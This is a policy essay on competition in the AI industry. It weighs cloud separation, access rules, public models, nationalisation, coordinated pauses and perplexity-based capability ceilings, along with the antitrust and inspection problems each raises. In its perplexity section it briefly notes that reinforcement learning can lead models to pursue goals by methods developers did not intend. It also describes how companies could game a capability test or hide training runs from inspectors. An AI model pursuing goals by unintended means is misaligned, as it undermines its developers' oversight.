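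Merger law has a different weakness, since many AI deals aren't quite mergers. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had held "material influence" over OpenAI since 2019 but had never gained control, so there was no merger to review. Microsoft didn't formally buy Inflection either, and Fortune (2024) reports critics' complaint that Big Tech uses such deals to avoid the scrutiny a full acquisition would get. The authority did treat the Inflection deal as a merger, but cleared it.

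The European Union has relied more on general rules than on lawsuits. Since September 2025 its Data Act has required cloud providers to help customers move to a competitor, and from January 2027 they can't charge for the move. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether to treat Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services as "gatekeepers", which would give the companies extra duties towards customers and rivals. Gahntz lists easier switching among the few measures that should help in most of the four scenarios for the industry.

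### Separating cloud companies from models

Even if switching were easier, Google would still sell compute to Anthropic while competing with it. Under structural separation, a company could sell compute or develop frontier models, but not both. The United States once applied structural separation to its railways. Some railways owned coal mines and had an incentive to give their own coal the best trains, so a 1906 law barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced.

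The argument for a similar separation in AI is that developers depend on cloud companies, a dependence that AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* also describes. A separated cloud company would still profit from that dependence, but it would have no model of its own to favour when chips were scarce.

Google would have to split its cloud business from DeepMind, and Microsoft would have to do the same with Suleyman's division. SpaceX would have to choose between xAI and renting data centres to xAI's rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic would hardly change, although their suppliers might also have to sell their shares in the two companies. No country has yet forced such a split on an AI company.

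A split could make AI more expensive. Google designs its chips and models to suit each other, and an independent DeepMind would have to pay a cloud company's profit margin. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Chilson (2025) objected more generally to government intervention in AI competition. Chilson argued that policymakers expand competition best by removing old regulations and resisting new ones, and that AI will itself help small teams compete with larger ones. This is plausible for companies that make films or software with AI, but less convincing for companies that want to train frontier models. The price of compute keeps most of them out, and deregulation would lower that price only a little.

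### Access rules for businesses that build on models

Access rules would regulate how AI developers treat the businesses that depend on their models, without changing ownership. In *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners*, published by Brookings, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argue that whoever controls the infrastructure for AI applications will decide whether entrepreneurs or a few large companies build them. They propose barring model providers from unjustly discriminating in price, speed or quality of service to hold back competitors and help their own applications.

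The programming start-up Windsurf is an example of why this might matter. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude at short notice, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the company. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said, understandably, that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, but Windsurf's customers lost a model they liked. Anthropic also sold its own programming tool.

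Enforcing such a rule would depend on what counts as "unjust". A discount for large customers is normal business, unlike a deliberate delay for competitors, but the two can be hard to tell apart from outside. If a start-up's requests take three seconds and the developer's own application gets answers in one, the cause could be sabotage or a busy data centre. A regulator would need the developer's internal records to find out.

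Rules of this kind can also be short-lived. Wheeler's Federal Communications Commission adopted one, the net neutrality rule for internet providers, in 2015. The commission repealed it in 2017 and restored it in 2024, and a court struck it down in January 2025.

Access rules also conflict with safety when a developer has a good reason to refuse customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April 2026. A duty to serve everyone on equal terms would need an exception for dangerous models, and a developer could then claim that a model was dangerous whenever it wanted to shut out a competitor. The government or a court would have to check such claims.

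Developers too may need protection from the companies that own phone, browser and email platforms. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) describes how Google, Meta and Microsoft have connected new personal agents to products that people already use. Google's assistant draws on 29 such products. An independent agent that can't read its user's calendar is less useful, however good its model is. Colville expects that if one or two agents came to dominate, their owners would charge merchants high commissions and favour partners and advertisers.

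Meta decided to bar rival general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's business service starting in January 2026. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the policy during its investigation, and the European Commission opened its own investigation. The intervention came much faster than in the Google search case because the Italian authority could act before finishing its investigation.

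### Public compute and public models

Governments can also try to create alternatives to the companies instead of regulating them. The modest version is to buy compute and share it among researchers and small companies. A US task force estimated in 2023 that a national facility of this kind would cost $2.6 billion over six years, which Anthropic, at its recent rate, spends on compute and infrastructure in about 24 days. A pilot of the facility has been running since January 2024.

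A more ambitious version is for public institutions to build models themselves. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released one called Apertus in September 2025, along with its training data and methods, so outsiders can study it in ways they can't study Claude or GPT. Schneier and Sanders also point to public AI laboratories in Spain and Singapore in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund in February 2025 for a few very large data centres, which it calls gigafactories.

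Public models can give a hospital or a ministry AI that no foreign company or government can switch off, and public compute lets academics check companies' claims without the companies' help. These projects are very useful to people who can manage without the best model, but none is close to the frontier, so they don't change who builds the best models. Much of the money spent on them also goes to Nvidia, and some could go to the big cloud providers unless governments attach conditions to it, as Gahntz recommends.

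### Nationalising the companies

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders proposed in August 2026, when technology shares were falling, that the US government take over OpenAI and Anthropic if the companies fail, and divide each into two parts. The researchers would work in something like a national laboratory, supervised by Congress, and the data centres would become regulated utilities, like local electricity or water companies. Schneier and Sanders think the two companies might never make enough money to satisfy investors, because frontier models are expensive, similar to each other and out of date within months.

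Supporters of public AI laboratories argue that these could publish their models, refuse advertising and stop competing to train ever larger systems. The US government has taken over failed companies before. In 1976 it combined several bankrupt railways in the north-east into a new company, Conrail, which it ran until selling the shares to the public in 1987.

The plan depends on a crash, and investors don't yet expect one. They valued Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion in November. Schneier and Sanders put the whole federal research budget at $200 billion a year, so buying Anthropic at that price would take about seven and a half years of it.

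If a crash comes, taxpayers might have to pay for investors' mistakes. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for AI infrastructure in November 2025 but withdrew the suggestion after a public outcry. Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* argues against any rescue. The institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks AI is neither strategically vital nor essential to the economy, and that a failed AI company would be less likely than a failed bank to bring others down with it. A rescue would also encourage investors to take bigger risks next time. Schneier and Sanders oppose payouts to executives and investors, so their plan could avoid much of this problem if the government bought the models out of bankruptcy and left shareholders with their losses.

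A more serious worry is that the government would be a worse owner. Several readers of Schneier's blog thought the current administration would use the companies for control instead of the public good. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic lost business when it refused the military's demands, but the director of a national laboratory who refused them could be fired. As long as there are several private companies, a government that wants something objectionable has to find one that will agree, and people can learn that another one refused.

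A law could reduce this danger by banning particular uses and giving the laboratories' directors fixed terms, like those of the Federal Reserve's governors. These protections would depend on how willing Congress and the courts were to enforce them. Although the government can already force companies to accept some orders under the Defense Production Act, private ownership still offers some protection because it adds another group of people who would have to give in.

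A smaller public stake would change much less. In August 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, with no seat on the board. A similar stake in an AI developer would give the public a share of the profits but no say over what the company builds.

### Pausing together

In June 2026, four months after dropping its promise to pause alone, Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let AI developers pause together. OpenAI has similarly asked for "coordinated action, including slowing frontier development when needed", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. The Decoder finds this awkward because the same OpenAI post lists "Build an automated AI researcher" as one of the company's main goals.

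Companies that want a joint pause have to agree in advance on what would trigger it, which work would stop and who would decide when it could resume. The breach of July 2026, after which OpenAI paused some of its training and Anthropic carried on, shows how hard it is to choose a trigger. If one company's accident stopped everyone, careful companies would have to stop because of careless ones' mistakes, but if it stopped only that company, its rivals would gain from the accident and the pause wouldn't be joint.

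In November, Altman and Brockman proposed setting a limit in advance on how far AI may surpass people (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limit could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable, but a company would have to show that it has adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman don't say where it should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

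OpenAI wants shared rules partly so that careful companies don't fall behind, and says that pausing its own training and testing came "at a real competitive cost".

### Perplexity as a speed limit

A ceiling on capability needs a way to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester shows it a passage it hasn't seen before, one word at a time, and records the probability *p* that it had given to each correct word. For a passage of *N* words,

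perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*).

Suppose a model gave the four words of a short passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Multiplying them gives 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. The model was about as uncertain as someone guessing between four equally likely words each time. Real models work with fragments of words and much longer passages, and researchers usually quote the logarithm of the perplexity, called the pretraining loss. Lower perplexity means a better model, so a limit on capability would be a perplexity that no developer could go below.

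Lorica (2026) accepts in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that pretraining loss has tracked progress well while many other tests became too easy. This loss is also a single number that a developer can forecast before finishing a model. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures from GPT-3.5 onwards as a first step, although he wrote that this gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

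Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures, but argued that perplexity would make a poor limit by itself because it misses much of what makes models capable, companies could game it, and limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

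Perplexity misses so much because the test takes place after pretraining, the first stage of training, but before reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve problems and write code. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning. A perplexity limit would have either allowed both models or stopped both.

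A company gaming the measure would, unusually, want its model to look worse. It might, for instance, train its model without the kinds of text that the test used but its customers didn't need, such as old newspapers or poetry. The model would then predict the test passages badly but still write computer code as well as ever. Regulators could keep the passages secret and change them often, though they would also have to know roughly what each company had trained on.

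The push towards reinforcement learning may be the worst of the three problems, because a company at the pretraining limit could still use it to improve its models. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to reach its goals by methods its developer didn't want, and OpenAI stopped this stage of training after the July breach. A limit on pretraining could therefore move effort from a fairly well understood method to a riskier one.

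Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much a limit might slow progress. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability had risen 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (likely range 35% to 75%). If leading companies' closed models behaved the same way, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a limit, with a range of 16 months to nearly three years. Ivanov isn't sure they would. The slowdown might be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more money and people into everything else.

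An older idea is to limit the compute used in training. California's SB 53 includes a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in its definition of a frontier model. But 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less compute than that to train, in many cases far less. A limit at that level would have missed them. Perplexity is a better measure here because it falls when a company learns to train more efficiently, even if the company uses no more compute.

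Kaplan's objections are therefore stronger against using perplexity as the only limit than as one of several. According to Kaplan, Pachocki proposed combining perplexity with other measurements. A second limit on scores after reinforcement learning would cover o3, though those scores are easier to manipulate and the tests soon go out of date.

### The law on agreements between rivals

Competitors who agree to hold back their products are normally breaking the law. American courts treat agreements to restrict output much like price-fixing, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap engineering could be dangerous. The court refused to accept safety as a reason for suppressing competition.

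There is a good reason for this strictness. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. The carmakers had presented their cooperation as a joint effort to solve the pollution problem, and they settled without admitting guilt. AI companies could similarly use an agreement to limit how much safety work each of them does.

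Pachocki's version carries less legal risk than a formal agreement because, as Kaplan describes it, each developer would adopt common limits individually. But a court can infer an agreement from what companies say to each other in public, and leading executives have now discussed a common limit in some detail. A cartel could also use figures like those OpenAI and Anthropic published to check whether its members are keeping their promises.

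The companies could avoid most of the antitrust risk by involving the government. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, also lets officials sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used such agreements during the pandemic to coordinate suppliers of medical equipment. A law imposing the limit would reduce the risk further, because the companies wouldn't need to agree on anything. It would also give people outside the companies a say in where the limit is set.

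### Checking that companies keep to a limit

A limit that covered only products on sale would be easy to check, but a company could easily evade it by not releasing its strongest models. 机器之心 notes that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model scores well above Anthropic's best released model. OpenAI's figures also include an unreleased model. Outsiders know how good these models are because the companies chose to disclose the results.

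To check a limit on perplexity, inspectors would need each model as it was before reinforcement learning, test passages the company had never seen, and confidence that the company had shown them every model. Finding every model would be the hardest part. It would take 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running at 40% of their peak speed, a little over three months to perform 10²⁶ operations. That number of chips is less than 1% of the AI chips shipped in the last quarter of 2025. A company with a million chips could hide a training run of that size among its ordinary work unless inspectors could see what the chips were doing.

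Bremmer and Suleyman's technoprudential plan includes a third party that would monitor chips and data centres. Inspectors who tracked chips would at least know where to look, but ideas are harder to track. Lorica reports Anthropic's warning that companies could spend a pause finding better ways to train models, then make a large jump as soon as the limit rose.

The September accord requires companies to hire auditors by the end of December. These auditors could do some of this work, but each would be checking its own client. Rival companies have more reason to be strict, but they would learn each other's secrets. A public body would be a better choice for a limit this important, provided it could pay enough to keep people who understand the models.

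### Would a freeze protect the leaders?

Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports critics' fear that a slowdown among the largest companies would consolidate their power just as many smaller companies are trying to catch up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The leaders already have the customers, contracts and best models, so they have the most to gain if every company keeps its current position.

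The kind of limit determines whether companies would keep their current positions relative to each other. If a rule banned all large new training runs, companies behind the frontier could never catch up, and the critics would be right. Under a ceiling on capability, the leaders would have to stop when they reached it, but the others could keep going. A company eight months behind would reach the ceiling eight months later, and customers could then choose between more models of the same quality.

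The fixed-cost model can be used to estimate how many companies might survive under a ceiling. In the earlier example, a market with $400 billion in annual revenue and an entry cost of $16 billion supported five companies. If companies no longer needed to train a larger model every few months, the entry cost might fall to $4 billion. The market would then support √(400/4), or ten companies, provided customers still spent as much.

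But each company would also have to prove that its safeguards were adequate, and the leaders already employ large teams who know how to do that. If the proof cost $12 billion a year, the saving would disappear and the market would return to five companies. The leaders could also set the ceiling just above their own models, or persuade officials to interpret "adequate safeguards" as whatever they already do. The critics' argument is stronger against a ceiling designed by the leading companies than against ceilings in general.

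A ceiling also would not hold back developers in countries that didn't adopt it. OpenAI expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier. This would weaken the leading companies' position, but it would also shorten the time a limit on American companies would be useful.

### Which proposals do both?

Few of these proposals spread control and slow development at the same time.

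| Proposal | Who gains control | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Making cloud companies sell their stakes in AI developers | Mostly nobody new | Slightly faster |
| Separating clouds from models | Independent developers | Uncertain, perhaps faster |
| Access rules | Businesses that build on models | Probably slightly slower |
| Public compute and models | Researchers and smaller countries | Little, unless they reach the frontier |
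| Nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic | One government | Depends on that government |
| A ban on large training runs | Today's leaders | Slower |
| A ceiling on capability | Whoever sets and checks it | Slower |

A drawback of forcing Google to sell its shares in Anthropic is that Google would then have slightly more reason to compete hard. Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic, so if it takes business worth $1 billion in profit from Anthropic, it bears about $134 million of that loss through its stake.

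Separation wouldn't add a frontier developer, since DeepMind already exists, but it would leave DeepMind like OpenAI, with enormous bills for compute and no advertising income to pay them. That might put DeepMind under more pressure to release models early. Apart from this pressure, more competition need not mean more danger, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, adding a team sometimes makes a disaster less likely.

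Access rules are a fairly good option because they don't add another competitor to the race, and they reduce what a company can win by being first, since the winner can't use its model to take over its customers' businesses as well. In Gan's example of three racing companies, halving the commercial prize would lower the hurdle for accepting a month's delay from about 8.3% to 4.5%. Nobody knows how much access rules would shrink the prize, and it might be by much less than half. They also wouldn't limit what the frontier developers build, which is the source of most of the danger.

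Nationalisation is usually proposed as a way to change who controls AI, but it concentrates control further. Congress could use it to slow down OpenAI and Anthropic, as Schneier and Sanders want, but Google, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers would still be racing. A government worried about China might well tell the two laboratories it owned to speed up.

A ceiling would slow development more directly than the other remedies, provided it also covers reinforcement learning. In Gan's model, when one rule binds every company, the number of companies no longer affects how fast they go. Separation, new entrants and public laboratories would then be much less likely to speed up development, because companies at the ceiling couldn't get further ahead by hurrying. Without a ceiling, the same measures could make the race worse. That is a reason to put a limit in place before trying to increase the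 number of frontier developers, and to have a public body set it rather than the current leaders.

Each additional developer makes a limit on AI development harder to enforce, because officials have another company to inspect. They could probably learn to supervise five frontier developers with a few dozen very large data centres, if they had the staff and legal powers. With fifty developers, training models on as few as 30,000 chips each, one dishonest developer could break the limit before anyone noticed, and the honest developers would know this could happen.
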